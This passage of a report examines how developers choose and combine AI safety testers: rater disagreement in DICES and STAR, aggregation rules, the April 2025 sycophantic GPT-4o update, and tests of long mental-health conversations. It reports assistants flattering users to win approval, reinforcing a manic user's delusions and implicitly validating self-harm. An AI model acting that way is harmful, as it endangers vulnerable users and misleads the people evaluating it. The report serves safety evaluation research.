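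A developer could separate these effects by recruiting Singaporeans and equally fluent English speakers from elsewhere, then randomly telling half of each group to attack the model and the other half to use it sincerely. Everyone would get the same number of hours, and judges who knew Singapore would count the different kinds of failure. If the Singaporeans found more under both sets of instructions, their background would be the likely reason. If background made no difference and the instructions affected both groups equally, the developer could rewrite the instructions, which would cost much less than recruiting abroad. The developer could also use the same data to estimate the value of adding testers, by drawing random sets of 10 or 20 from each group and counting the kinds of failure each set had found.

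A tester's background and instructions probably also affect each other. Knowing what the names Siva and Razif imply helps a Singaporean tester look for prejudice in a story, but is of little use if the task is to find a password in three hours.

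## What testers notice and how their judgements are combined

A tester may draw out a bad reply that nobody records as a failure because the raters don't see what is wrong with it. In one test conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot answered, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Of 104 Americans who judged this reply, 61 called it unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters.

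Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) chose this conversation as an illustration in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, so it is probably an extreme case. Only 23 Black and 25 White raters judged it, so the gap of 34 percentage points could easily be off by 20 points. But a developer that had asked five White colleagues might well have recorded no failure.

### Who calls a reply unsafe

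The conversation comes from DICES, a pair of datasets that researchers at Google and two British universities built to study such disagreements. Most safety datasets have three to five raters per conversation, too few to compare groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two samples with far more raters, both drawn from about 8,000 conversations of up to five turns in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. For the first, 173 raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 raters for each. For the second, 123 raters in the United States, recruited to balance age, gender and ethnicity, each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers discarded 19 of these raters' work as careless, which left 104.

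Raters answered detailed questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems in the chatbot's last reply. If a rater answered yes to any of them, the researchers counted that rater's overall rating as "unsafe". In the second sample, about a third of the ratings were "unsafe" and just over 60% were "safe".

Homan and colleagues then analysed both samples with multilevel models, which account for differences in how strict raters are and how bad conversations are, and estimate the additional effect of a trait such as gender. Ethnicity on its own had no clear effect, apart from a mixed category of seven people, but it did matter in combination with other factors. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation something other than safe, while East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call it unsafe.

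The estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating also rose with the severity of the conversation. For Indigenous raters, it rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 percentage points for White raters. However, the study had only ten Indigenous raters, so a few unusual people could have produced much of this difference. The paper is also inconsistent about age, reporting fewer "safe" ratings from older raters in one place and more "unsafe" ratings from younger raters in another.

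The lynching example is consistent with the absence of an overall ethnic effect. Black and White raters may agree about hundreds of conversations and disagree sharply about a few. Those few matter most to a developer looking for failures, but they barely affect an average over 1,340 conversations.

### Raters from the group under attack

If these disagreements arise because some people know more about a particular insult, developers could give each conversation to the people it concerns. Google DeepMind tried this in January 2024. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a model. When the task was to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about, say, Black women, the raters were normally Black women. Medical professionals judged medical conversations for the same reason. To measure the effect of matching, the researchers also gave some of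 the hate and stereotype conversations to raters outside the targeted group.

Raters from the targeted group said the model had definitely or probably broken the rule in 45% of cases. For outsiders, the paper's text gives 30% but its table gives 39%. The table also gives 41% for outsiders on both hate speech and stereotypes, which cannot combine to 30%, or even quite to 39%, so the true gap is probably about 5 percentage points rather than 15. The gap was clearest for hate speech (50% against 41%). For stereotypes (44% against 41%), it could easily be due to chance.

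The two sets of raters also objected to different things. Members of the targeted group more often flagged indirect allusions and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often flagged conversations in which the user said something hateful and the model did not object, and they were more likely to accept a reply if it contained a disclaimer. A developer that used only members of the group would therefore gain some objections but lose others.

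Red teamers from the targeted group were not significantly better than others at getting the model to break the rules. For this kind of harm, a developer with a small budget should probably match raters to the targeted group before matching red teamers.

Weidinger and colleagues also added a way to settle disagreements. Two raters scored each conversation on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. If their scores were at least two points apart, an arbitrator, matched in the same way, read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then added their own score and reasons. The researchers kept all three scores. Arbitrators typically weighed both raters' arguments. Their reasons showed that some disagreements had little to do with identity. For example, raters had understood the instructions differently and disagreed about whether a fictional story containing a stereotype broke the rule.

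All these raters were checking conversations against rules that the developer had chosen, but users notice other things. The researchers compared the STAR conversations with real ones that users had flagged for bad model behaviour, and sorted them all by subject. About 30% of the users' conversations fell into a group about advice and recommendations, compared with about 1% of the STAR ones. Many of the users' complaints may have been about useless answers rather than harmful ones, but the clerk's conversation would also have started near that group.

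### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have more raters and find group differences that are mostly small. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. These raters scored 1,000 AI-generated images, selected partly because earlier raters had disagreed about them. When a Black and a White rater scored how harmful they personally found an image, the probability that the Black rater gave the higher score was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure for women compared with men was 0.55. The gaps shrank when raters estimated how harmful others would find the image, so developers that ask for such estimates may lose some of the benefit of a varied pool.

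Small average differences could still change verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary safety tests by drawing a panel of five raters from one group and another five from everyone else, then averaging each panel's scores. They repeated this 100 times. Black, Latino and South Asian raters each flagged as biased 24 to 28 images that the other raters usually passed, about 6% of the 450 images in the bias category. Age made little difference to verdicts on violent or sexual images.

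Raters' judgements vary with their country as well as their ethnicity. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 candidate papers and found only eight datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. They grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's zone helped predict their ratings even after the researchers accounted for age, gender and (where recorded) ethnicity.

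They then counted the items that only one of four broad cultural groups would call unsafe. One was an online comment that began "Disgusting!" and asked how long the Catholic Church would take to "wise up". All five raters from more traditional countries considered it harmful, but none of the eight from secular countries did. Such items made up roughly 10% of most datasets, or about 3% under a stricter definition. Most of the datasets concern online comments or deliberately provoked replies, so neither figure is an estimate of how often ordinary conversations with an assistant would divide people in this way.

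People may notice few safety problems in ordinary conversations. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States talk to two unnamed models at once about a subject of their choice. The researchers work for Prolific, a company that recruits participants for such studies. Participants declared a tie in only 10% of their overall verdicts, but in 65% of their verdicts on trust, ethics and safety. Both models may have behaved equally well in most of these conversations, or participants may not have known what to look for. Either way, a vote on which model is better mostly measures something other than safety.

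These participants' preferences differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Published tester pools have included few old people, so developers may have a poor idea of what older users like. However, a preference for one model is not evidence that the other did harm.

### How little a category reveals about a person

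The average Black woman's rating is an unreliable guide to any particular Black woman's rating. Social scientists call inferring an individual's rating from the group average the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters, using data from 5,002 Americans who had rated online comments as toxic or not. They trained a model to predict each person's ratings from that person's earlier ones, then let it also learn patterns shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

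The extra information did not significantly improve the predictions. For women, the score out of 100 was 62.23 without information about gender and 62.25 with it. When the researchers assigned people to groups at random, it was 62.41. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports a similar result for larger language models. Training them on raters' gender, age, race and education hardly helped, but training them on a person's own ratings helped a lot.

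These experiments are a demanding test of whether demographics help predict people's judgements. If a model is already given a woman's ratings of twenty comments, which show how strict she is, adding her gender may not improve its predictions, even if gender partly explains her strictness. Orlikowski and colleagues also expect group information to be more useful when the comments are about those groups, as in STAR.

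In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. The content of the requests explained 27%. Ethnicity on its own did not help to predict ratings. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher scores, and more educated people gave lower ones. Tester pools tend to be well educated, so they could be slightly too lenient.

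*Who and What?* (2026), which analyses ratings of offensive language from several countries, finds that concern about care, a moral value rather than a demographic category, is the only trait with a consistent effect of its own. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between two actions in everyday scenarios, and their tendencies were similar across all the recorded groups. These raters were not asked about harm, but the result is a reason not to assume that groups differ on everything.

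However, a trait can explain very little of the variation and still matter to a developer. Suppose that 40% of one group and 30% of another group of the same size call a reply unsafe. Group membership then explains only about 1% of the variation in ratings, because people within each group disagree so much. Even a gap as large as the one in the lynching example, 70% against 36%, would explain only about 12%, although most of one group would call that reply unsafe and most of the other would not.

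This evidence weakens the case for filling quotas with one person per category. A single Black rater would have had about a 30% chance of not flagging the lynching reply, and nobody could have told whether that rater was typical. Several raters per group are better, especially where the possible harm concerns that group. A developer could also show candidates conversations with known but subtle failures and hire people who spot the ones that others miss, whatever their demographics. This method relies on known failures, so it would help least with kinds of failure that nobody has recognised yet.

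### How a minority's judgement disappears

Even a well-chosen pool of testers can produce a result that shows no harm if the developer combines their judgements badly. Suppose ten raters read the warehouse clerk's conversation, in which the assistant gradually encourages his belief in a special mission. Three have had a manic episode, so they recognise what is happening and score the harm at 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The other seven see a kind assistant and a grateful man, and score it at 0.

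The majority vote is that the assistant has done nothing wrong. The average score of 1.2 is below the middle of the scale, so averaging gives the same result. If the developer keeps only the final label, nobody who later reads the results will learn that three people saw a serious harm.

A threshold rule records a failure when at least a set number of raters see serious harm. Reporting by group gives a separate verdict for each group of raters. Both would catch this failure, but they also produce false alarms. The last column of the table shows how often each rule would flag a harmless conversation if each rater independently had a 5% chance of mistakenly seeing serious harm in it.

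| Rule for ten raters | Verdict on the clerk's conversation | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all raters | No failure | Less than 0.01% |
| Average score of at least 2 | No failure | Less than 0.01% |
| At least three raters see serious harm | Failure | 1.2% |
| At least two raters see serious harm | Failure | 8.6% |
| Any rater sees serious harm | Failure | 40% |
| Majority within either group (three with experience of mania, seven without) | Failure, according to the three | 0.7% |

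A threshold of one would give the developer far too many false alarms, though it might still be worth using for a harm as severe as encouraging suicide. A threshold of three works well here, but only because the pool happens to include three people who recognise mania. No rule for combining judgements can catch a problem that none of the raters noticed. If people who recognise mania made up 3% of raters, a random pool of ten would include two or more of them only about 3% of the time.

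Adding more raters doesn't necessarily help either. If most potential raters would miss the harm, a majority vote is more likely to miss it as the number of raters grows. Suppose that 30% of potential raters would recognise the harm. With five raters drawn at random, a majority would recognise it 16% of the time. With ten raters this falls to 5%, and with a hundred it is practically zero.

Reporting by group does best in the table, but the developer has to know which groups to report. Few developers would think to ask raters about mania. If they ask about many traits, they will get many small groups, and some will raise false alarms. With ten groups of three raters each, about 7% of harmless conversations would get a false alarm from a majority of at least one group.

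Saakyan and colleagues use a more careful version that accounts for groups having few raters. They use each group's ratings to estimate the probability that most people in that group would call an item unsafe, then multiply this by the probability that most people in every other group would call it safe. An item counts as culturally sensitive if the result exceeds 50% for any group. For the clerk's conversation, which all three raters in one group and none of the other seven raters called unsafe, the result would be about 93%.

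But very little evidence can trigger the rule. With four groups of three raters, two "unsafe" ratings out of twelve are enough if both come from the same group, because the result is then 57%. A stricter cut-off of 70% would exclude that case and keep the clerk's. Saakyan and colleagues also warn that always siding with the group that objects may lead to assistants that refuse too much. Developers could instead treat the objection as a reason to look more closely, or change the assistant's behaviour only in some countries.

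Arbitration, as in STAR, uses raters' reasons as well as their scores. If one of the three raters who recognised mania explained that the assistant never asked the clerk how much he was sleeping, an arbitrator who had seen nothing wrong might change their mind. But arbitration starts only if the first two raters disagree. If the developer picked two of the ten raters at random, there would be a 47% chance that neither had recognised mania, and the conversation would then pass without discussion. Arbitration therefore works best when at least one of the first two raters is matched to the possible harm.

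Experts' judgements are also hard to combine with other people's. In the second DICES sample, in-house safety experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe that the majority of ordinary raters called safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%. But among the images that Rastogi and colleagues studied, raters trained in safety policy often passed biased images that the more varied raters flagged. Part of this contrast probably comes from how the researchers combined the ratings, since the rule they choose can change how much a group of raters appears to notice. DICES counted a conversation as unsafe only if a majority of about a hundred people objected, and typically only a third did. For the images, the researchers took the higher of each person's two scores, one for harm to themselves and one for harm to others, and then used the most common result.

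Replacing ordinary raters with experts would not remove the disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), specialists who rated an AI's replies about mental health applied systematically different standards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to combine testers' judgements with other kinds of evidence when it decided whether to release the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. It trusted the offline evaluations and the A/B test over the expert testers who felt that something was off. Those testers were employees with long experience of designing the model's behaviour, and they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery itself.

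According to OpenAI, none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although it had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The good offline results therefore showed only that the model did well on other measures. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and the people this update flattered were not malicious.

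Another weakness of the A/B test was that one of its measures was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had trained the update partly on clicks of the same kind, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A test that measures approval will tend to favour a model that has learned to win approval, whether or not the model has become more helpful.

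This case suggests that more representative testers would not solve the problem. The people in the A/B test were real users, and a perfectly proportionate sample would probably have approved of the update too, because many people enjoy praise. The update's harm would have been hard to see even if every harmed user had complained. Suppose that 80% of users normally click thumbs up, that 100,000 users try each version and click once, and that the new version causes 0.15% of its users to click thumbs down instead of up. Approval would fall by 0.15 percentage points, which is less than the typical random difference between two samples of that size.

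Representative users could have helped if OpenAI had, for example, asked them a week later whether they regretted a decision they had made on the model's advice. OpenAI could also have had raters with relevant experience read some of the conversations. Users know best what they want and how they use an assistant, but they may be poor judges of whether it is flattering them.

Expert testers' doubts should not always decide whether a model is released. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and it has not reported how often testers had vague doubts about the others. If they felt that something was off nearly every time, their doubts about this one were weak evidence. If they had rarely felt it before, OpenAI should have delayed the release. A developer could check how well testers' doubts predict problems by recording them before each release and comparing them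 with what happens afterwards. It could also borrow from STAR and ask a doubtful tester for examples and reasons, which someone outside the launch team would weigh against the other results. A transcript in which the model praises a reckless plan is much harder to ignore than a comment that the model seems "slightly off".

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and monitored early use over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then announced that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could block a release even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy to its release evaluations, improve its A/B tests, and explain even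 small updates publicly.

OpenAI announced these changes within about a week of the release, before they could have had any measurable effect. Its later tests of GPT-6 Astra covered emotional reliance, so it has added at least one of the subjects missing in April 2025. It is still unclear whether OpenAI now gives a tester's unease more weight when the numbers are good. Better evidence would be a case in which testers' objections led OpenAI to hold back an update that users liked, along with an account of what the testers had noticed.

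## People in crisis and long conversations

OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance, but a healthy tester cannot develop it in an afternoon. Dependence can take weeks to develop, and a delusion may take hundreds of messages to form. People in crisis probably also write and read messages differently from testers who imagine being in crisis, though how much this matters for testing is uncertain.

### What a short session leaves out

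A person's state of mind can affect every message they send, including those that don't mention it. The warehouse clerk, who is barely sleeping, might change the subject mid-sentence, take a neutral answer as a sign, and come back to the same question at four in the morning. A tester can copy his claim about a special mission but has to guess how else he would behave, and all of this may influence the assistant's replies.

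Memory can help or harm a user in crisis. An assistant with memory may approvingly bring up a mission the user described two weeks earlier, while one without it may treat a man who mentioned suicide yesterday as if he were well today. A tester on a new account will see neither problem.

Early tests were also very short. Most conversations in Anthropic's 2022 project ended within four turns (a turn is one message from the user and the assistant's reply), and those in the DICES datasets within five. A longer conversation is more likely to contain a harmful reply, even if the risk per reply stays the same. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a four-turn conversation has a 0.4% chance of containing a harmful reply, and a 400-turn conversation has a 33% chance. A developer could make up for this difference by running 100 four-turn conversations in place of each 400-turn one. But if replies get riskier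 as a conversation goes on, short conversations will miss the riskiest ones.

OpenAI's August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For instance, ChatGPT might refer a user to a crisis line at the first mention of suicide, yet give an unsafe answer much later in the same conversation. One reason may be that a model treats the earlier replies in a conversation as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, as Anthropic explained in December 2025. If so, an assistant that has agreed with a user fifty times is more likely to agree again.

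OpenAI also described a user, similar to the clerk, who enthusiastically announces after two nights without sleep that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might miss the danger or take the message as play, and its curious questions could subtly reinforce the belief. OpenAI had first focused on acute self-harm and was preparing an update that would make ChatGPT tell such a user to rest.

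Families and users have sued developers over conversations of this kind. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). A man with bipolar disorder alleges in another suit that ChatGPT deepened his delusions (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The family of a man who died by suicide after conversations with Google's assistant, Gemini, is suing Google for wrongful death (Tech Brew, *Google Gemini beefs up mental health support*, 2026).

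These are allegations, and no verdict is known in any of the four sets of cases. Lawsuits can't show how often such failures happen, but if full conversations become public in court, testers could learn from them how a real failure develops over weeks.

### OpenAI's work with clinicians

Developers can hardly recruit people in the middle of a crisis, so they mostly turn to clinicians. For an update to GPT-5 in October 2025, OpenAI had help from more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies, some analysed or rated the model's replies, and some gave general advice. OpenAI's list of their tasks does not include playing a patient, so they seem to have stood in for people in crisis mainly by rating replies, and much less by writing the messages such people might send.

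OpenAI estimated that the update reduced undesired replies by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject (see table). It counted any reply that did not fully comply with its guides as undesired, so the term covers slight shortcomings as well as dangerous advice.

| Subject | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall according to clinicians, on hard cases | Compliant replies on hard cases, graded automatically |
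|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% before, 97% after |

The clinicians saw less improvement even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which should have been easier to beat than the August 2025 version of GPT-5 used in the other two columns. OpenAI had reported that August that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. Perhaps the clinicians judged different conversations. Or perhaps they objected to replies that the automated grader accepted, in which case the automated scores would be too favorable.

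For the hard cases, OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to draw out bad replies, partly so that new models would still have room to improve. The scores on these cases therefore don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. A score of 92% doesn't mean that 8% of replies to users with psychosis were bad, and the earlier 27% doesn't mean that 73% were. The first column covers ordinary use, but OpenAI published the fall without the starting rate. A fall of 65% could be from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

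A product's results on test prompts can look very different from its results in real use. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, an assistant built for mental health. On benchmark prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drug use, 6.2% of Ash's replies contained potentially harmful content, compared with 18% to 52% for six general-purpose models. The researchers also audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash. Clinicians confirmed three conversations about self-harm without a crisis intervention, a rate of three in 800, and none with a suicide risk in which Ash had failed to offer crisis resources. The lead author works for Ash's maker, and the clinicians could confirm only failures that the audit had flagged.

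OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of judgements about whether a reply was desirable, which OpenAI calls "fair" agreement. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If two clinicians each approved half the replies at random, they would agree 50% of the time, so 74% is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each approved 80% of replies at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 74% would be only slightly better than chance. A model's score can therefore depend noticeably on which clinicians rate the replies, especially if only one reads each reply.

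### What developers tested next

Anthropic's results suggest that testing with single messages can miss a lot. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.3% of single requests that posed a risk of suicide or self-harm, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of multi-turn conversations on the subject. On claude.ai, where Anthropic gives the model standing instructions, it behaved appropriately throughout 94% of these conversations.

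The two tests use different standards, and a long conversation has more replies that can go wrong, so the gap doesn't prove that the model gets worse with length. The 60% also has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, about what 50 independent conversations would give. The low figure still matters because other companies build products on Claude. A person in distress may be using one whose maker has not added such instructions, although Anthropic encourages developers to do so.

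Anthropic's policy experts wrote a description of each user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model wrote the user's messages. The experts then read some of the conversations and noticed that Fable 5.1 sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way to cope, or endorsed a user's fears about seeking help. These replies always discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support as well, so a tester who checked only for refusals and a hotline number would have passed them.

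In December 2025, Anthropic used real conversations for a different test. Users had shared these conversations through a feedback button, and some contained poor replies by older models. Anthropic had newer models take over partway through. In conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. In conversations where an earlier model may have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time.

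Anthropic had not selected the conversations in the second test for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. Anthropic also attributes the low score partly to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. The smaller Haiku 4.5, which pushes back more, scored 37%. But the clerk's conversation is of the second kind. A model could recover well when a user has mentioned suicide and still keep praising a man's mission.

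The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that OpenAI's offline evaluations typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. In August 2026, OpenAI reported results from conversations with simulated users. In those about self-harm, 90.1% of replies by the new GPT-5.6 Sol complied with policy, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced, a decline OpenAI called statistically significant. The share of replies that violated policy had tripled.

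These are shares of replies, and the difference is larger for whole conversations. If violations occurred independently, 51% of 20-reply conversations would contain none at the old rate and 12% at the new one. Violations probably cluster in some conversations, so the real shares of violation-free conversations are likely to be higher. The simulated users were also adversarial, and OpenAI had again chosen cases that earlier models handled badly.

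OpenAI released the model anyway. Its tests with real users had shown no increase in undesired replies, and it promised to investigate why the two results differed. This was better evidence than the clicks it wrongly relied on in April 2025, because OpenAI was measuring bad replies instead of approval. But the GPT-5.1 addendum had warned that such measurements have wide error bars because the failures are rare. If 100,000 people try each version, about 150 in each group will show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If 1% of those 150 get a bad reply from the old model and 3% from the new one, that is one or two people against four or five, a difference that could easily be chance.

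In September 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals what the user intends. It also tested "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. OpenAI reported significant gains on all these tests. Safety context addresses cases where a user mentions suicide one day and opens a new chat the next, but it can only help if the system recognised the first sign.

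Google has published less about its testing. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, announced that Gemini would show a one-touch link to crisis services and keep it visible for the rest of the conversation. Clinical experts helped develop the module that points users to support. Google has also trained Gemini not to agree with false beliefs. The announcement contains no test scores, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the training still works late in a long conversation.

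### Independent tests

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and revised or wrote a list of weighted criteria for a good reply for each conversation. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%.

The models seldom wrote anything harmful and mostly failed by doing too little. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step that the clinician had specified for getting the person help. The reply was often generic or incomplete rather than useless. The researchers examined 200 such conversations, and in 5.5% of them the model never offered a way to get human help.

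Models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on multi-turn conversations. Rein and colleagues don't attribute this gap to length, since the multi-turn conversations may be harder for other reasons. Nearly all of these conversations have only three user messages, which clinicians wrote in advance, so the user cannot become more hopeful or more desperate in response to the model.

They also published 20 much longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, between trained red teamers and one of Google's lighter Gemini models. Eighteen (90%) contained at least one violation. Sycophantic engagement was the most common, appearing in 15 conversations, and ten reinforced psychosis. The red teamers were trying to cause failures and used only one model, so 90% is not an estimate of how often long conversations go wrong. The result does suggest that people who are probably well can cause this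 kind of failure if they keep going, which gives some support to using them as stand-ins. However, 40 exchanges can fit into one evening, so these conversations can't show what happens to someone who talks to an assistant every night for two months.

Clinicians had great difficulty agreeing on where a conversation had gone wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.64 when they checked final replies against the criteria, but only about 0.03 when they judged each turn of the same conversations, and Rein and colleagues dropped the turn-by-turn analysis. A developer therefore can't count on a few clinicians to find the message at which the clerk's conversation became dangerous, even if they agree that the last reply is bad.

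A model can also fail by becoming more distant. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues had 43 American therapists and trainees role-play five fictional clients with the open model OLMo-2-32b. Each client revealed seven risk factors for suicide, one per message, in an order randomised for each client. The therapists put prepared statements into their own words and checked every reply against five criteria. As the signs of risk accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the person to keep talking.

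This is the opposite of the clerk's problem, in which the assistant is too eager to continue. A developer that fixed only one problem might make the other worse, for example by training a model to end conversations that seem unhealthy. Language may also affect how a long conversation fails. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) used profiles of virtual patients to put models under pressure over many rounds in English and Chinese, and reports that language and culture changed both the form and the timing of failures.

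### Clinical knowledge and lived experience

Clinicians know things about good replies that other people often don't. According to research that Judd and colleagues cite, asking patients about suicide does not give them the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts. A rater who believed that asking does give people the idea might mark a model down for it. Clinicians can also turn some of their knowledge into rules for others to apply. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) developed seven criteria for replies to users who show signs of psychosis, and tested whether AI models could grade replies against them.

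Experience with patients also helps clinicians recognise when a simulated patient is unrealistic. In *Designing an LLM-Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People with Depression* (2025), psychotherapists complained that simulated patients were "too willing to accept suggestions". Clinicians can probably do this work at less risk than someone who was recently suicidal, and many seem willing to do it. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) reports more than 100 applications to an open posting, from which seven clinicians were hired after interviews and a paid trial.

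Clinicians may be worse at writing a user's messages because they mostly know people who have reached a clinic, and someone who confides in an assistant may be avoiding one. Judd and colleagues caution that the therapists in their study may be quite different from the people most likely to use chatbots for support in a crisis. The therapists' median age was 44, and 93% had an advanced degree.

The role-played clients also revealed a risk factor in every message, whereas OpenAI's figures suggest that no more than about a third of suicidal users' messages contain any sign of risk. The design was reasonable because it let Judd and colleagues measure the effect of each risk factor. But a model that responds well to seven clear disclosures may still miss a single disclosure between questions about a phone contract and a recipe.

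Clinicians may also misread a user's messages. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated how suicidal simulated users were, and 71.6% of their 208 ratings matched the level the researchers had specified. Of the 59 mismatches, 53 were lower than specified. Clinicians may underestimate risk in written messages, or the program simulating the users may have failed to convey the intended risk. Asking people who have been suicidal to read the same messages would help distinguish between these explanations.

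People with lived experience might also notice harm in a reply that is meant kindly. When users described restrictive eating, Fable 5.1 tended to calculate figures such as calorie estimates, mostly to persuade them to eat more. Anthropic's policy experts regard such numbers as potentially harmful because users may measure themselves against them. A healthy tester could easily take the reply for sound nutritional advice, while someone who has had an eating disorder may remember being harmed by similar numbers. Anthropic has not published a multi-turn score for disordered eating and relies on its experts' reading of the conversations.

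However, people who have recovered from a crisis differ from people who are still in one. The clerk would praise the assistant during his manic episode and perhaps be horrified by the same conversation a year later. A recovered person can give the later judgement but may not remember how the messages felt at the time. One person's experience of psychosis may also be a poor guide to another's, and those who volunteer to revisit it may have recovered better than most.

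Developers and researchers have begun to ask people who have been in crisis for their views. Anthropic is working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is gathering advice from clinicians, researchers and people who have coped with suicidal thoughts. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm, violence from a partner, or substance misuse described their experiences, then rated how well GPT-4 and Claude had understood their own accounts and whether the replies were relevant and empathetic. A clinician can't directly judge whether someone else feels understood, but a person can find a reply empathetic even if it leaves out help they need.

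Studies comparing clinicians' and recovered patients' judgements of the same replies are hard to find. A useful one would ask clinicians and people who have recovered from the condition in question to read complete long conversations, mark harmful replies and explain why. It would need several people from each group, because clinicians disagree so much among themselves. If the recovered patients consistently marked replies that the clinicians had passed, and the clinicians changed their minds after reading the reasons, developers would be missing failures by relying on clinicians alone. A second study could ask each group to write messages for the same fictional user, then check which set was closer to real conversations that users had agreed to share.

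Until someone runs these comparisons, developers could reasonably have people who have been through a crisis write or revise the user's side of a test, and have clinicians judge whether the replies are safe. Each group should be able to object to the other's work. A psychiatrist may know that the clerk needs sleep and a doctor, but someone who has been manic may be better at guessing how he would respond if the assistant told him that.

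## Teenagers

An adult tester posing as a 13-year-old can remember being that age, and so has more experience to draw on than a healthy tester playing someone with mania. But ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, so almost no adult knows what it is like to be 13 and have it on their phone.

Although nearly two thirds of American teenagers use chatbots, minors are almost absent from the known tester pools. Consent rules make them harder to recruit, and many tests consist of trying to obtain material that a minor shouldn't see, which few parents would allow. Even adults can find this work hard. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* (2026) reports that former contractors described it as alarming, and that some feared they might be generating or preserving abuse material.

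Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare four widely used red-teaming datasets, which define harm by people's preferences, successful jailbreaks, breaches of a model's safety rules, or a standard list of subjects such as violence and self-harm. None of these definitions takes the user's age into account, so a reply that suits an adult but not a 12-year-old would probably count as harmless.

### Adults posing as minors

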